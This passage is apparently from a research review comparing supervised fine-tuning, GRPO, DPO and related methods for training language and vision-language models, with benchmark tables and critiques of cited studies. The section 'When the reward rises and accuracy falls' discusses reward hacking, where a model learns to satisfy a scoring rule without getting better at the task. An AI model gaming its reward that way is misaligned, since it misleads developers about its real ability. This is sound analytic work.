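After 150 steps, pass@1 had more than doubled and pass@256 had barely changed. Pass@256 fell clearly only with longer training. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only three on new ones. By then the model was largely fitting its 2,000 training problems, so repeating them may have contributed as much to the fall in pass@256 as reinforcement learning itself.

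Changing the algorithm made little difference. Six methods, including PPO and DAPO, scored within about five points of each other at pass@1 on new Omni-MATH problems. DAPO scored 26.5%, 1.4 points more than GRPO, but needed three to six times as many samples per batch. More rollouts per question raised pass@k slightly, while a small KL penalty lowered it. Raising the trained model's sampling randomness to match the original model's recovered only part of the pass@k lost in training.

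By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SFT on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its starting model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues consider this the main difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, because a teacher's text can contain steps that the student would never have sampled.

One objection to these findings is that pass@k gives the starting model too much credit. With hundreds of attempts, a model can reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and one right answer is enough for the problem to count as solved. Cai and colleagues summarise work that judges the reasoning traces as well as the answers and finds that reinforcement learning does promote correct reasoning. Yue and colleagues' manual checks suggest that faulty reasoning does not fully explain the starting model's results. They checked 25 of the hardest problems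 that the starting model solved on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 24 had at least one sound trace. However, the checks cover only a few dozen problems, and one sound trace among many attempts does not show how often the model reaches right answers through faulty reasoning.

In another reply, Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), which reports that prolonged, carefully controlled reinforcement learning does let models solve new problems. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in their longer runs, but they used a small, uniform set of questions. The two results are compatible if training on a narrow range of problems caused the loss in those runs.

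Cai and colleagues try to get past the dead zone directly, in experiments on five text-only models with seven or eight billion parameters. They sample each training problem 256 times to find those at or just beyond the model's limit. They then train the model with SFT on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, followed by GRPO. Three such rounds raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across three mathematics tests. The models could then solve 226 of 538 test problems that they had failed in all 256 attempts before training.

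In the same comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average, which appears to support Yue and colleagues, but individual results moved widely in both directions. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 73.6% to 55.4%, while Qwen3-8B rose from 91.7% to 96.4%. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B rose from 12.2% to 36.7%, though some of that gain may have little to do with reasoning. Qwen3-8B is built to write long traces, yet it solved none of the AIME problems at pass@1 before training. This suggests that many of its responses reached the length limit or put the answer where it could not be scored. If so, learning to finish within the limit would raise the score and look like a new ability.

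Both SFT and GRPO contributed to the gains from the three-round method. Most SFT sets contain tens of thousands of examples, but here about 60 teacher solutions supplied successes on problems where the model had none of its own to reinforce. This is consistent with Yue and colleagues' result for teacher traces and with how GRPO computes the advantage. When every rollout for a problem fails and receives the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so the first correct solution has to come from another source.

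## Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO on the same data

A fair comparison of SFT and GRPO trains a copy of the same model with each method on the same questions, then scores both copies the same way. Three studies of vision-language models come close to this. Yu and colleagues trained four Qwen models and tested them on four mathematical benchmarks. *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* trained one of those models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and tested it on mathematics and general knowledge. *VisualSphinx* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained the same model on artificial logic puzzles and tested it on new puzzles and four outside benchmarks.

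The table gives average accuracies in per cent. The tests and scoring differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Starting model | Before | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 |
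| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.3 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 51.4 |
| Feng and colleagues, outside benchmarks | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 49.9 | 42.9 | 53.8 | – |
| Feng and colleagues, new puzzles | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29.3 | 49.5 | 55.9 | – |

GRPO gave similar gains in all three studies. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average by 5.3 points for Yu and colleagues, 4.8 for the Huawei team and about 4 on Feng and colleagues' outside benchmarks. SFT changed the same model's average by +4.7, +1.1 and −7.0 points, respectively. The disagreement over whether GRPO beats SFT therefore comes mostly from differences in the SFT results. This is plausible, because the result of SFT depends on who wrote the solutions and how.

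### Weak and strong models

Yu and colleagues drew the questions for both methods from the same thirteen existing collections on geometry, charts, tables and school science. They ran SFT for three passes over about 50,000 traces, and GRPO for two passes over about 30,000 questions, with ten rollouts per question.

Yu and colleagues conclude that SFT works better for weak models and reinforcement learning for strong ones. The GRPO scores alone only weakly support this. SFT beat GRPO by 1.6 to 2.0 points on the three weaker models, with no sign that its lead shrank as the models got stronger, and GRPO's 0.6-point lead on the strongest model is small enough to be noise. The trend is clearer for DAPO. SFT beat DAPO by 2.0 points on Qwen2-VL-2B and 0.7 on Qwen2-VL-7B, then trailed it by 0.1 on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2.4 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. "Strong" here refers to accuracy before training, not size, since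 the newer 3B model started ahead of the older 7B one.

SFT's lead over GRPO on the weakest model, Qwen2-VL-2B, comes from MathVerse, where SFT raised the score by 8.2 points and GRPO raised it by 1.0. Across the other three benchmarks, GRPO scored slightly higher than SFT (34.6% against 34.3%), and SFT lowered the MathVision score from 16.2% to 14.5%. Because MathVerse shares sources with the training data, SFT may have taught the model to solve some kinds of geometry problem found in that data without improving its reasoning much.

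Yu and colleagues' explanation is that weak models produce too few correct rollouts. This is plausible but unconfirmed, since they do not report how often all ten rollouts failed.

A cold start helped GRPO on every model, by 3.3, 4.5, 3.4 and 1.0 points from the weakest to the strongest. When DAPO followed the cold start instead, the benefit fell from 7.0 points on the weakest model to 3.6, 1.6 and −0.1 on the stronger ones. Adding GRPO after SFT gained 1.6 to 2.5 points on every model, with no trend by model strength. The shrinking benefit of a cold start therefore mostly reflects how well reinforcement learning did without one. The combined runs also had more training in total, so a longer run of GRPO alone would have been a stricter comparison.

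### Transfer to text and to ordinary pictures

Yu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions without images, from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). SFT improved on the starting model, GRPO alone did slightly worse than SFT, and SFT followed by GRPO matched or beat SFT. Training on image questions therefore carried over to text. SFT may have carried over well partly because some of the traces came from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, and a student could learn habits from them that help with any written problem.

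On five visual tests that need little reasoning, SFT and GRPO usually scored within two points of each other. Both lowered the average for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 69.3% to 67.4% with SFT and 67.1% with GRPO. The methods differed more on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. SFT lowered that score by 4.3 to 7.3 points on the three models tested, while GRPO lowered it by 2.1 and 2.5 points on two of them and raised it by 1.3 on the strongest.

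### 2,000 examples against 20,000

Yu and colleagues trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 20,000 examples to study the effect of data volume. With up to 5,000 examples, SFT beat GRPO on every model and benchmark, and SFT on 2,000 examples roughly matched GRPO on 20,000. With more data, GRPO kept improving while SFT levelled off or declined.

SFT has more to learn from in each example than GRPO does, because it sees a worked solution from a capable teacher. The training schedule probably also widened the gap. GRPO ran for 200 steps of 512 questions regardless of subset size, or about 102,000 questions in total. It therefore went through a subset of 2,000 questions about 51 times and a subset of 20,000 about five times. SFT made ten passes over the small subsets and three over the largest. Repeating the same questions so often may account for some of GRPO's weakness on small subsets, and a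 shorter run might have scored higher.

Two studies of text-only models found the opposite pattern, one at each end of the scale. *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on at most 100 counting problems. In each, the model must filter and transform a range of numbers, then compute a result such as the sum. GRPO beat SFT by 8.4 to 10.9 points on new problems. Chaudhry's SFT used only the model's own correct solutions, with no stronger teacher, so SFT's efficiency in Yu and colleagues' experiments may have come more from the teacher's knowledge than from the method.

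*DeReason* (2026) compares the methods on larger data sets, using the same science and mathematics problems for both, and reports that SFT comes to outperform reinforcement learning as the data grow. Yu and colleagues' finding that GRPO makes better use of large data sets therefore does not always hold.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

When Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO on 5,000 or 10,000 questions, the reward rose throughout training, but accuracy on benchmarks such as We-Math rose at first, levelled off and then fell. They call this pattern "deceptive rewards" and attribute it to reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the scoring rule without getting better at the task.

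Ordinary overfitting would look much the same. Most of the reward depended on matching a known answer, which leaves few loopholes. But 200 steps cover 5,000 questions about 20 times, which can be often enough for a model to start memorising the answers. Yue and colleagues' longer runs on text showed a similar gap between training problems and new ones. Testing on unused questions from the same collections would help to tell the explanations apart, because a model that had memorised answers would stop improving on them, while one that had learned a trick for earning reward would keep scoring well.

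Runs that began with SFT ended with lower rewards but higher benchmark accuracy than runs of GRPO alone. Yu and colleagues infer that SFT gives GRPO a more stable starting point that is less prone to overfitting. The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop, because the model saved once the reward levelled off was worse than an earlier one.

### Hard questions, easy questions and long traces

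To build its data set, Eureka-Distill, the Huawei team first trained a Qwen2.5-VL model on 1,000 text-only traces from DeepSeek-R1. That model then answered each image-based question eight times, and the team kept the shortest correct trace, which gave about 34,000 examples. For SFT, the team made five passes over these traces with the vision encoder and connector frozen. For GRPO, it made two passes over the same questions, with eight rollouts per question and the same reward weights as Yu and colleagues.

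The results varied a good deal by benchmark. MMStar is a general test of visual understanding.

| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVision | MathVerse | MathVista | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.1 | 42.3 | 66.4 | 53.5 | 63.2 |
| SFT | 29.7 | 47.2 | 65.6 | 53.6 | 60.8 |
| GRPO | 29.0 | 52.1 | 72.6 | 55.1 | 66.5 |

To see where the gains came from, the team ran the original model 16 times on every question and sorted the questions into five difficulty levels, from those it answered correctly at least 12 times to those it answered correctly at most once. GRPO raised accuracy at every level. SFT lowered accuracy on the easiest questions, but it helped more as questions got harder and raised accuracy more than GRPO did at the hardest one or two levels. Part of this pattern in SFT would appear with any training, because a model has little room to improve on questions it nearly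 always answers correctly. That does not affect the comparison between SFT and GRPO at the same level.

SFT's average barely changed because these benchmarks contain many easy questions. Even on MathVision, the hardest of the five, SFT's advantage on difficult questions put it only 0.7 points ahead of GRPO.

The two models' responses also differed greatly in length and wording. Responses averaged 337 tokens after GRPO, close to the original length, but were more than ten times as long after SFT. In the MathVision responses, the SFT model wrote "wait" 249,091 times, while the original and GRPO models never did. The test has 3,040 questions, so that is about 20 times per response if the count covers all four test runs, or 80 if it covers only one. The SFT model's word choices differed most from the original's at the start of sentences, where words such as "first", "alternatively" and "wait"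 determine the next step. Such turns give the model a chance to try another approach on a hard problem, but on an easy one they give it more chances to abandon a correct answer.

The team allowed responses of up to 24,000 tokens, so the length limit probably explains little of the losses on easy questions. Chen and colleagues saw far larger declines after SFT, with a limit of only 800 tokens.

### A thousand text traces against 34,000 visual ones

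The 1,000 text-only traces worked better than the 34,000 visual ones. SFT on the text traces alone raised the average score across the five benchmarks to 52.5%, compared with 51.4% for Eureka-Distill, and scored higher on every benchmark. A vision-language model can evidently learn ways of reasoning from text and apply them to images.

However, this comparison does not show that text traces are better in general. DeepSeek-R1 generated the text traces, while a small model trained on those traces generated the visual ones. Training on the visual traces produced a model slightly worse than the one that generated them. The team had also selected the text questions for difficulty and variety.

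Other groups have found advantages for both text-only and visual training data. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved more on visual tests after SFT on text-only traces than on two public sets of visual traces, which the paper suggests were too simple. *Mage-VL* (2026) reports a better average over 24 image benchmarks when text-only mathematics and code data replaced visual instruction data before reinforcement learning. However, in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a model trained on traces for image questions did better than one trained on text traces, and it remained better after reinforcement learning on text alone.

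### Five ways of combining SFT and GRPO

Since SFT did better on hard questions and GRPO on easy ones, the Huawei team tried to combine the strengths of both methods. GRPO alone had reached 55.1%.

- **Two stages (51.4%).** GRPO followed four passes of SFT. The average was the same as after SFT alone, and cutting SFT to one pass did not help.
- **Interleaving (53.6%).** During one training run, questions that the model failed in every rollout received the SFT loss, and all others received GRPO. Applying the SFT loss to every question made it dominate training.
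- **Progressive hints (54.9%).** For failed questions, the model at first saw a full written trace, then only its opening, and finally nothing. The given text received an SFT loss with a weight of 0.2, and GRPO trained the part that the model wrote itself.
- **Data mixing (54.0%).** The GRPO model wrote 230,000 correct responses, the team added about 13,000 long traces for questions it could not solve, and SFT on the mixture produced a new model.
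- **Merging (54.3%).** The team averaged the parameters of the SFT and GRPO models without further training. A quarter of the weight on the SFT model worked best.

None of these beat GRPO alone on average, although the gap for progressive hints was only 0.2 points and that model did slightly better on MathVision and MMMU. Long traces made up only about 5% of the mixed data, but the model trained on it learned to write long responses even to questions that didn't need them. Its responses on MMStar grew from 187 to 1,999 tokens, and its accuracy there fell by 3.8 points.

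The two-stage result conflicts with Yu and colleagues' finding that SFT before GRPO added 1.0 point on the same model. It also conflicts with *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), which reports that the combination consistently beats either method alone. Yu and colleagues followed that paper's data recipe. Trace length may explain the conflict. After SFT on Eureka-Distill, a fifth of the model's rollouts soon reached the 4,000-token limit and training crashed, so the team raised the limit to 16,000. Yu and colleagues ran GRPO after SFT with a limit of 4,096. Nobody has run the two-stage recipe on both sets of traces with the other settings held fixed.

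### Training on logic puzzles

Feng and colleagues began with about 4,000 pattern questions from the Chinese civil service examination. They used language models to extract the rules behind these questions, vary the rules and write programs that draw new images, producing 660,000 puzzles. A puzzle shows four pictures that follow a rule, such as a shape moving steadily to the left, and the solver must choose the option that comes next.

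Feng and colleagues compared GRPO with two versions of SFT, using 10,000 puzzles for each. GRPO used puzzles of intermediate difficulty and a reward of 1 for the correct option. The first version of SFT used Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own responses to random puzzles, whether or not they were correct. The second used responses from Qwen2.5-VL-32B that ended in the correct option, and its scores appear in the table at the start of the section.

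The GRPO model scored highest on all five tests, beating the better of the two SFT models by 4.6 to 10.4 points. Both SFT models did better than the original model on puzzles but worse on MathVista, We-Math and MMMU-Pro. SFT on the larger model's responses lowered the We-Math score from 61.2% to 44.5%.

Feng and colleagues caution that they did not match the supervision, the number of training tokens or updates, or the computing budget, and that they ran each configuration once. They say the results do not isolate the effect of the training algorithm. They also selected puzzles for intermediate difficulty only when training with GRPO.

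The SFT responses were also poor training data. Feng and colleagues report that open vision-language models without special training do little better than chance on these puzzles. Filtering responses by their final answer therefore keeps many lucky guesses, along with the false reasoning behind them.

SFT on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own unchecked responses raised its score on the test puzzles from 29.3% to 39.9%. This is surprising because the low starting score suggests that most of those responses were wrong. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes something similar in text-only models, which improved after SFT on model-written traces that all ended in wrong answers. The paper attributes this to the traces containing useful steps and resembling the student model's own writing. For the puzzles, a simpler possibility is that the model learned to finish with a clearly marked option.

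### The KL penalty and easy questions

DAPO drops the KL penalty and discards questions that every rollout gets right. The Huawei team tested each change separately on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and both made results worse.

Without the KL penalty, the reward collapsed after about 300 steps, response lengths swung widely and the average fell from 55.1% to 52.9%. Keeping the penalty but leaving out the questions that the original model answered correctly eight times out of eight lowered the average to 52.8%. At first, these easy questions affect training only through the penalty, which, according to the team, keeps the model close to its original, correct behaviour on them. The nearly identical drops fit this explanation, but removing the questions also made the training set smaller. If the explanation is right, easy questions should make no difference without the penalty, but the team did not test this.

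Other studies disagree about the penalty's effect. In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, removing the penalty or changing its size changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 points when a model was trained on 5,000 examples with a variant of GRPO. *GuirlVG* (2025), which trains Qwen2.5-VL to locate buttons and other items on a screen, reports that the penalty's strength clearly affects results. Yu and colleagues got better results on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with DAPO, which has no penalty, than with GRPO, but DAPO also differs from GRPO in other ways.

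The length of training could explain some of this. The Huawei run lasted about 530 steps, and the damage began after step 300. Yu and colleagues' DAPO runs covered roughly 120 larger batches, so they may have ended before any collapse. The DAPO run by Wang, Guo and colleagues on the same 7B model collapsed in its later stages, which is consistent with this explanation. No study has varied the penalty and the length of training together.

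### Why the SFT results differ

The evidence is most direct for the choice of teacher. The Huawei team trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two sets of text traces for the same 1,000 questions. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, the average rose from 50.3% to 52.5%. With traces from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, it fell to 48.7%, although the model trained on them also wrote responses 8 to 15 times as long as the original model's. For text-only models, *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) describes 55 pairings of eleven teachers with five students. The students' scores varied widely across pairings, so a teacher that suits one student may not suit another.

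Yu and colleagues propose that traces do least harm when they resemble the student's own output. SFT on their traces, which came from other Qwen models, preserved accuracy on three general visual tests better than SFT on Eureka-Distill. Eureka-Distill was also generated by a Qwen model, a Qwen2.5-VL trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, although Yu and colleagues describe it as coming from a different kind of source. The teacher's model family therefore cannot explain the difference in accuracy. The style and length of R1's reasoning might explain it, as might the questions, which also differed between the two sets.

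The effect of trace length is harder to separate from that of the teacher. When Deng and colleagues shortened R1's traces, they recovered most of the accuracy that SFT had lost, so length, or the repetition that comes with it, clearly matters in some cases. Length may also explain why SFT gained 4.7 points for Yu and colleagues and only 1.1 for the Huawei team, but this is conjecture until someone trains on short and long traces for the same questions. The Gemini result shows that long traces alone are not enough to produce good reasoning.

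The strength of the base model cannot explain the disagreement in the table, because SFT helped, barely helped and did harm with the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The amount of data had no consistent effect either. Training on 1,000 traces worked better than training on 34,000 in the Huawei experiments. As data grew, SFT levelled off in Yu and colleagues' experiments but kept gaining on reinforcement learning in *DeReason*.

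Chaudhry tested whether poor tuning of SFT explained GRPO's advantage on the counting problems. The study tuned SFT with 27 runs over learning rates and numbers of passes but used a single borrowed recipe for GRPO, which still won clearly. Part of GRPO's advantage came from learning on fresh text. When Chaudhry repeated SFT three times, each time on new correct solutions from the latest model, it closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap between the methods. Easy problems also supplied most of the correct solutions in the SFT data. In the set of mixed difficulty, only 595 of 7,961 solutions came from the hardest third of the problems. None of the three vision-language studies reports a comparable search, so the effect of tuning on these models is unknown.

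Differences in answer extraction can distort any of these comparisons. On the same 1,000 MathVista questions, untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 60.0% for Feng and colleagues, 66.4% for the Huawei team and 67.7% for Yu and colleagues. For untrained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Feng and colleagues report 33.6% and Yu and colleagues 61.4%. GRPO on puzzles raised the 3B model to 47.6% in Feng and colleagues' tests, still well below Yu and colleagues' score for the untrained model. Feng and colleagues took the answer from a marked box or the last option mentioned, whereas Yu and colleagues used a language model to extract it from the untrained model's response. The prompts also differed.

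In Chaudhry's experiments, rewarding a model for stating a final answer, right or wrong, raised its average accuracy over eight sampled responses from 42.5% to 60.3%. When the model instead gave its single most likely response, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.7%. The gain in sampled accuracy came from presentation alone, and some of the improvement that vision-language studies credit to SFT or GRPO could have the same source. To find out how much, the research groups would have to score one another's saved responses with a common procedure, which none of them has done.

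## Preference optimisation against GRPO

DPO and MPO usually train offline, on pairs collected in advance, while GRPO trains online, on responses that the model writes as it learns.

### Fixed pairs and fresh attempts

Offline training takes less compute because a model can compute the probability of an existing text in a single pass, and developers can reuse one set of preference pairs for several models. GRPO has to generate new responses token by token at every step, which often takes most of the computing time.

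Fixed pairs also go out of date. Suppose a model starts out misreading the triangle's 40° as 46°, and the rejected responses all contain that mistake. Once the model stops making it, the model learns little more from those pairs. If the model now fails to halve 140°, no pair contains the new mistake, but GRPO's next batch of rollouts would, and the reward would penalise it.

DPO can use more kinds of feedback than GRPO. It needs only a judgement that one response in a pair is better, which can come from a person, a stronger model or a technique such as hiding the image. If the model never solves a question, the preferred response can come from another source. GRPO needs a score for every new response during training, and a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal. However, GRPO also uses the model's success rate on each question, which a single pair doesn't capture.

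DPO can also be run online, in rounds. In each round, developers sample several responses from the current model, pair correct ones with incorrect ones and train on the pairs. If two of eight responses to a question are correct, they can form up to 12 pairs. Resampling keeps the training data close to what the current model produces, but it requires most of the compute that GRPO uses for generation.

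### All three methods on the same problems

*Seeing Isn't Enough* (Lau, Nguyen and Low, 2026) is the newest comparison of SFT, DPO and GRPO. It starts from the observation that vision-language models solve fewer problems when the text is given as an image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved 50.9% of the MATH-500 problems from text and 39.9% from black-on-white images of the same text. It scored 52.9% when it first transcribed the image and then worked from the transcript, so it could read the words, though it may read less carefully when it goes straight to solving the problem. Newer models have a smaller gap. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% from text and 77.8% from images.

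Their method, TIGER, uses this gap to select training data. Each model attempted about 45,000 mathematics problems in both forms, and Lau and colleagues kept those that it solved from text but not from the image. This left 1,586 problems for InternVL3.5-1B and between 3,401 and 4,043 for each of three Qwen models. The three training methods used them as follows:

- SFT trained the model to give, from the image, the correct response that it had written from the text.
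- DPO used that response as the chosen one and the model's failed attempt from the image as the rejected one.
- GRPO used only the image and the known answer, with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

The model itself generated the responses used for SFT and DPO, so differences between teachers cannot affect this comparison. The table gives averages over four tests with ordinary images: MathVista, MathVerse, MathVision and EMMA, which covers chemistry, coding, mathematics and physics. "GRPO on text" is a control that used the same problems in text form.

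| Model | Before | SFT | DPO | GRPO on text | GRPO on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 24.4 | 24.3 | 25.8 | 25.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 34.4 | 36.4 | 35.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.0 | 41.1 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0 | 52.3 | 53.2 | 55.3 | 59.0 |

GRPO on images beat both SFT and DPO on every test with every model, including two further tests of text shown as images. On one of these, the image version of MATH-500, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 58.3% to 59.6% with SFT, 62.0% with DPO and 64.8% with GRPO. Neither SFT nor DPO was consistently better than the other.

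GRPO's lead was largest on Qwen3-VL-8B, partly because the vision-only version of MathVerse, which puts the question inside the image, resembles the training task. On that version, the model's score rose from 36.9% to 51.4% with SFT, 40.7% with DPO and 59.0% with GRPO. But GRPO also did better on EMMA, which is much less like the training data. It raised the score from 30.6% to 36.3%, while SFT lowered it to 24.1% and DPO to 27.8%.

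On the three Qwen models, GRPO on text did better on average than SFT or DPO on images. This is a strong result for reinforcement learning because the text control was at a disadvantage. The model had already solved all these problems from text, so many of its groups must have contained eight correct answers, which gave it nothing to learn from. For the same reason, the gap between the two GRPO columns is probably larger than the true benefit of training on images.

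The choice of problems mattered too. InternVL3.5-1B averaged 32.8% on all six tests after GRPO on the selected problems and 30.7% after GRPO on random sets of the same size. Both averages were higher than those after training on the selected problems with SFT (28.9%) or DPO (28.5%).

Some of GRPO's gains may come from more responses reaching an answer within the 2,048-token limit, which applied in both training and testing. The average length of InternVL3.5-1B's responses to the MATH-500 pictures fell only slightly after GRPO, from 690 tokens to 655, but the standard deviation fell from 538 to 355. This suggests that fewer responses were very long, so fewer probably reached the limit before giving an answer.

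### More passes over the same pairs

The main runs used three passes over the data for SFT, one for DPO and 15 for GRPO. To check whether this difference explained the result, Lau and colleagues extended SFT and DPO to 15 passes on the two Qwen2.5-VL models. Neither method improved on either model. On the 7B model, SFT fell from 41.1% to 40.8% and DPO from 41.2% to 41.0%. On the 3B model, SFT fell from 36.4% to 34.5%, and DPO stayed at 35.4%.

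Even with the same number of passes, GRPO uses far more compute than DPO. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 15 passes of GRPO over 3,701 problems, with eight rollouts each, generate about 444,000 new responses, while 15 passes of DPO reuse the same 7,402. The control shows that DPO did not do worse because it had too few passes, but its data may have had too little variety. DPO had one pair per question here, while the MMPR data for MPO had up to 15.

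Stale pairs are a less likely cause. At a batch size of 128, one pass of DPO takes about 29 updates, which leaves the model little time to move away from the responses it started with. Training on text the model didn't write does more harm. When Lau and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's own correct responses with the solutions supplied with the problem collection, its MathVision score after SFT was 19.2% instead of 26.8%, below the 25.1% it had before any training. After DPO, it was 25.0% instead of 26.7%. DPO may be less sensitive to such text because its loss depends on the difference between two responses, whereas SFT trains the model to make every token of the new text likely.

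### Attention to the image

Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. Lau and colleagues compared these weights before and after training on 100 images. In both Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GRPO on images increased attention to visual tokens across the early to deep layers, while SFT broadly reduced it.

More attention to the image does not necessarily mean better use of it. In another of their experiments, they inserted each trained model's internal representations of the image into the untrained model. If training had made these representations more useful, the untrained model should solve more problems. On the MATH-500 pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rose from 70.9% to 74.0% with the representations from SFT, 73.9% with those from DPO and 75.2% with those from GRPO. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 59.2% to 61.8% with SFT and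 63.4% with GRPO, and did not change with DPO. SFT therefore made the image representations more useful even though the model attended to them less.

Qwen3-VL-8B correctly transcribed the text in 484 of the 500 pictures both before and after GRPO, but its wrong answers on those 484 fell from 133 to 77. Lau and colleagues also measured what share of the model's internal state on image problems lay along directions associated with step-by-step reasoning on text. This share was 0.315 before training, 0.317 after SFT, 0.321 after DPO and 0.377 after GRPO. The changes for SFT and DPO are well within the standard deviation of about 0.02.

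### MPO, GSPO and the two in sequence

TIGER tested plain DPO, which lacks the supervised loss that improves MPO. *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared MPO with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that applies clipping to whole responses, and recorded the compute each used. It also tested MPO followed by GSPO, a sequence called Cascade RL.

MPO used about 200,000 pairs. GSPO used about 70,000 questions, chosen partly because earlier responses to them were correct between 20% and 80% of the time. Groups of responses to such questions are likely to include both right and wrong answers. All runs started from InternVL3.5-8B after SFT. The scores are averages over seven reasoning tests, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

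| Training after SFT | GPU hours | Average (%) | Gain (points) | Gain per 1,000 GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.6 | – | – |
| MPO | 300 | 56.3 | 2.7 | 9.0 |
| GSPO, one episode | 5,500 | 57.3 | 3.7 | 0.67 |
| GSPO, two episodes | 11,000 | 58.2 | 4.6 | 0.42 |
| MPO, then GSPO | 5,800 | 60.3 | 6.7 | 1.16 |

The sequence scored 2.1 points higher than two episodes of GSPO with about half the compute. MPO gained 13 times as much per GPU hour as GSPO, but that rate applies only to a short run. Nobody knows how MPO would perform with 5,500 GPU hours and a correspondingly larger set of preference pairs.

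The gains from MPO and GSPO are roughly additive. MPO alone gained 2.7 points and one episode of GSPO alone gained 3.7, for a sum of 6.4, while running MPO and then GSPO gained 6.7. GSPO therefore worked about as well after MPO as it did without it. A second episode of GSPO took as much training as the first but added only 0.9 points, so a developer would do much better to run MPO before one episode of GSPO than to run GSPO twice.

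The 300 hours may not include the time spent sampling MPO's pairs. Wang, Gao and colleagues reused responses from an existing data set, and their table does not show whether it includes the time taken to generate them. Sampling would have had to take about 3,700 GPU hours to bring MPO's gain per hour down to that of one episode of GSPO. MPO's compute advantage is therefore fairly safe, though it would be smaller for a developer starting without such a data set.

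Wang, Gao and colleagues applied the same sequence to models of many sizes. For the two largest mixture-of-experts models in the table, the second number is the count of parameters active for each token.

| InternVL3.5 model | After SFT | After MPO | After GSPO | Gain from MPO | Gain from GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25.7 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 2B | 38.5 | 41.1 | 50.7 | 2.6 | 9.6 |
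| 4B | 49.4 | 52.3 | 57.4 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| 8B | 53.6 | 56.3 | 60.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 14B | 54.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 30B (3B active) | 52.7 | 56.1 | 59.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| 38B | 57.7 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| 241B (28B active) | 60.4 | 62.4 | 66.9 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

Both stages raised the average score at every model size. GSPO usually added more, even though it came second, when the easiest gains had presumably been made. But on LogicVista, the logic test, five of the eight models scored lower after the GSPO stage, including the 30B model, which fell from 59.7% to 55.7%.

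The paper gives several reasons for putting MPO first. Collecting responses in advance makes reward hacking less likely, because the model cannot shift its output towards bad responses that earn a high reward. MPO also strengthens the model, so it produces better rollouts and trains more steadily in the online stage. Finally, several models can train on the same responses, which avoids generating a new set for each one. However, a model may learn less from another model's responses, as TIGER's experiment with foreign solutions suggests.

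Some of MPO's contribution could come simply from more training on good solutions. A useful but missing comparison is SFT on the chosen responses followed by GSPO, which would show whether the first stage needs the rejected responses.

### Questions about several images

*S2H-DPO* (Shukla, Jandial and Ross, 2026) compared DPO with GRPO on questions that involve several images. The training data have three levels of difficulty. The simplest questions concern one named image ("What is the color of the car in Image 2?"), the next require comparing named images, and the hardest require finding the right image first. In an example of the hardest level, the chosen response captions the image that contains a peacock, while the rejected one describes the images in general.

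They trained Qwen3-VL-2B with both methods and tested it on three multi-image benchmarks: MANTIS, BLINK and NLVR2.

| Qwen3-VL-2B | Before training | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANTIS | 47.0 | 53.9 | 61.3 |
| BLINK | 79.6 | 81.7 | 70.6 |
| NLVR2 | 49.7 | 50.6 | 61.7 |

The paper reports that GRPO beat DPO on MANTIS and NLVR2 and lost on BLINK, but it has probably swapped the MANTIS and BLINK labels in this comparison, because its main results give the same DPO model 53.9% on BLINK and 81.7% on MANTIS. If the main results are labelled correctly, GRPO beat DPO on BLINK and NLVR2 and lost on MANTIS. A swap would not affect the averages, which are 64.5% for GRPO and 62.1% for DPO.

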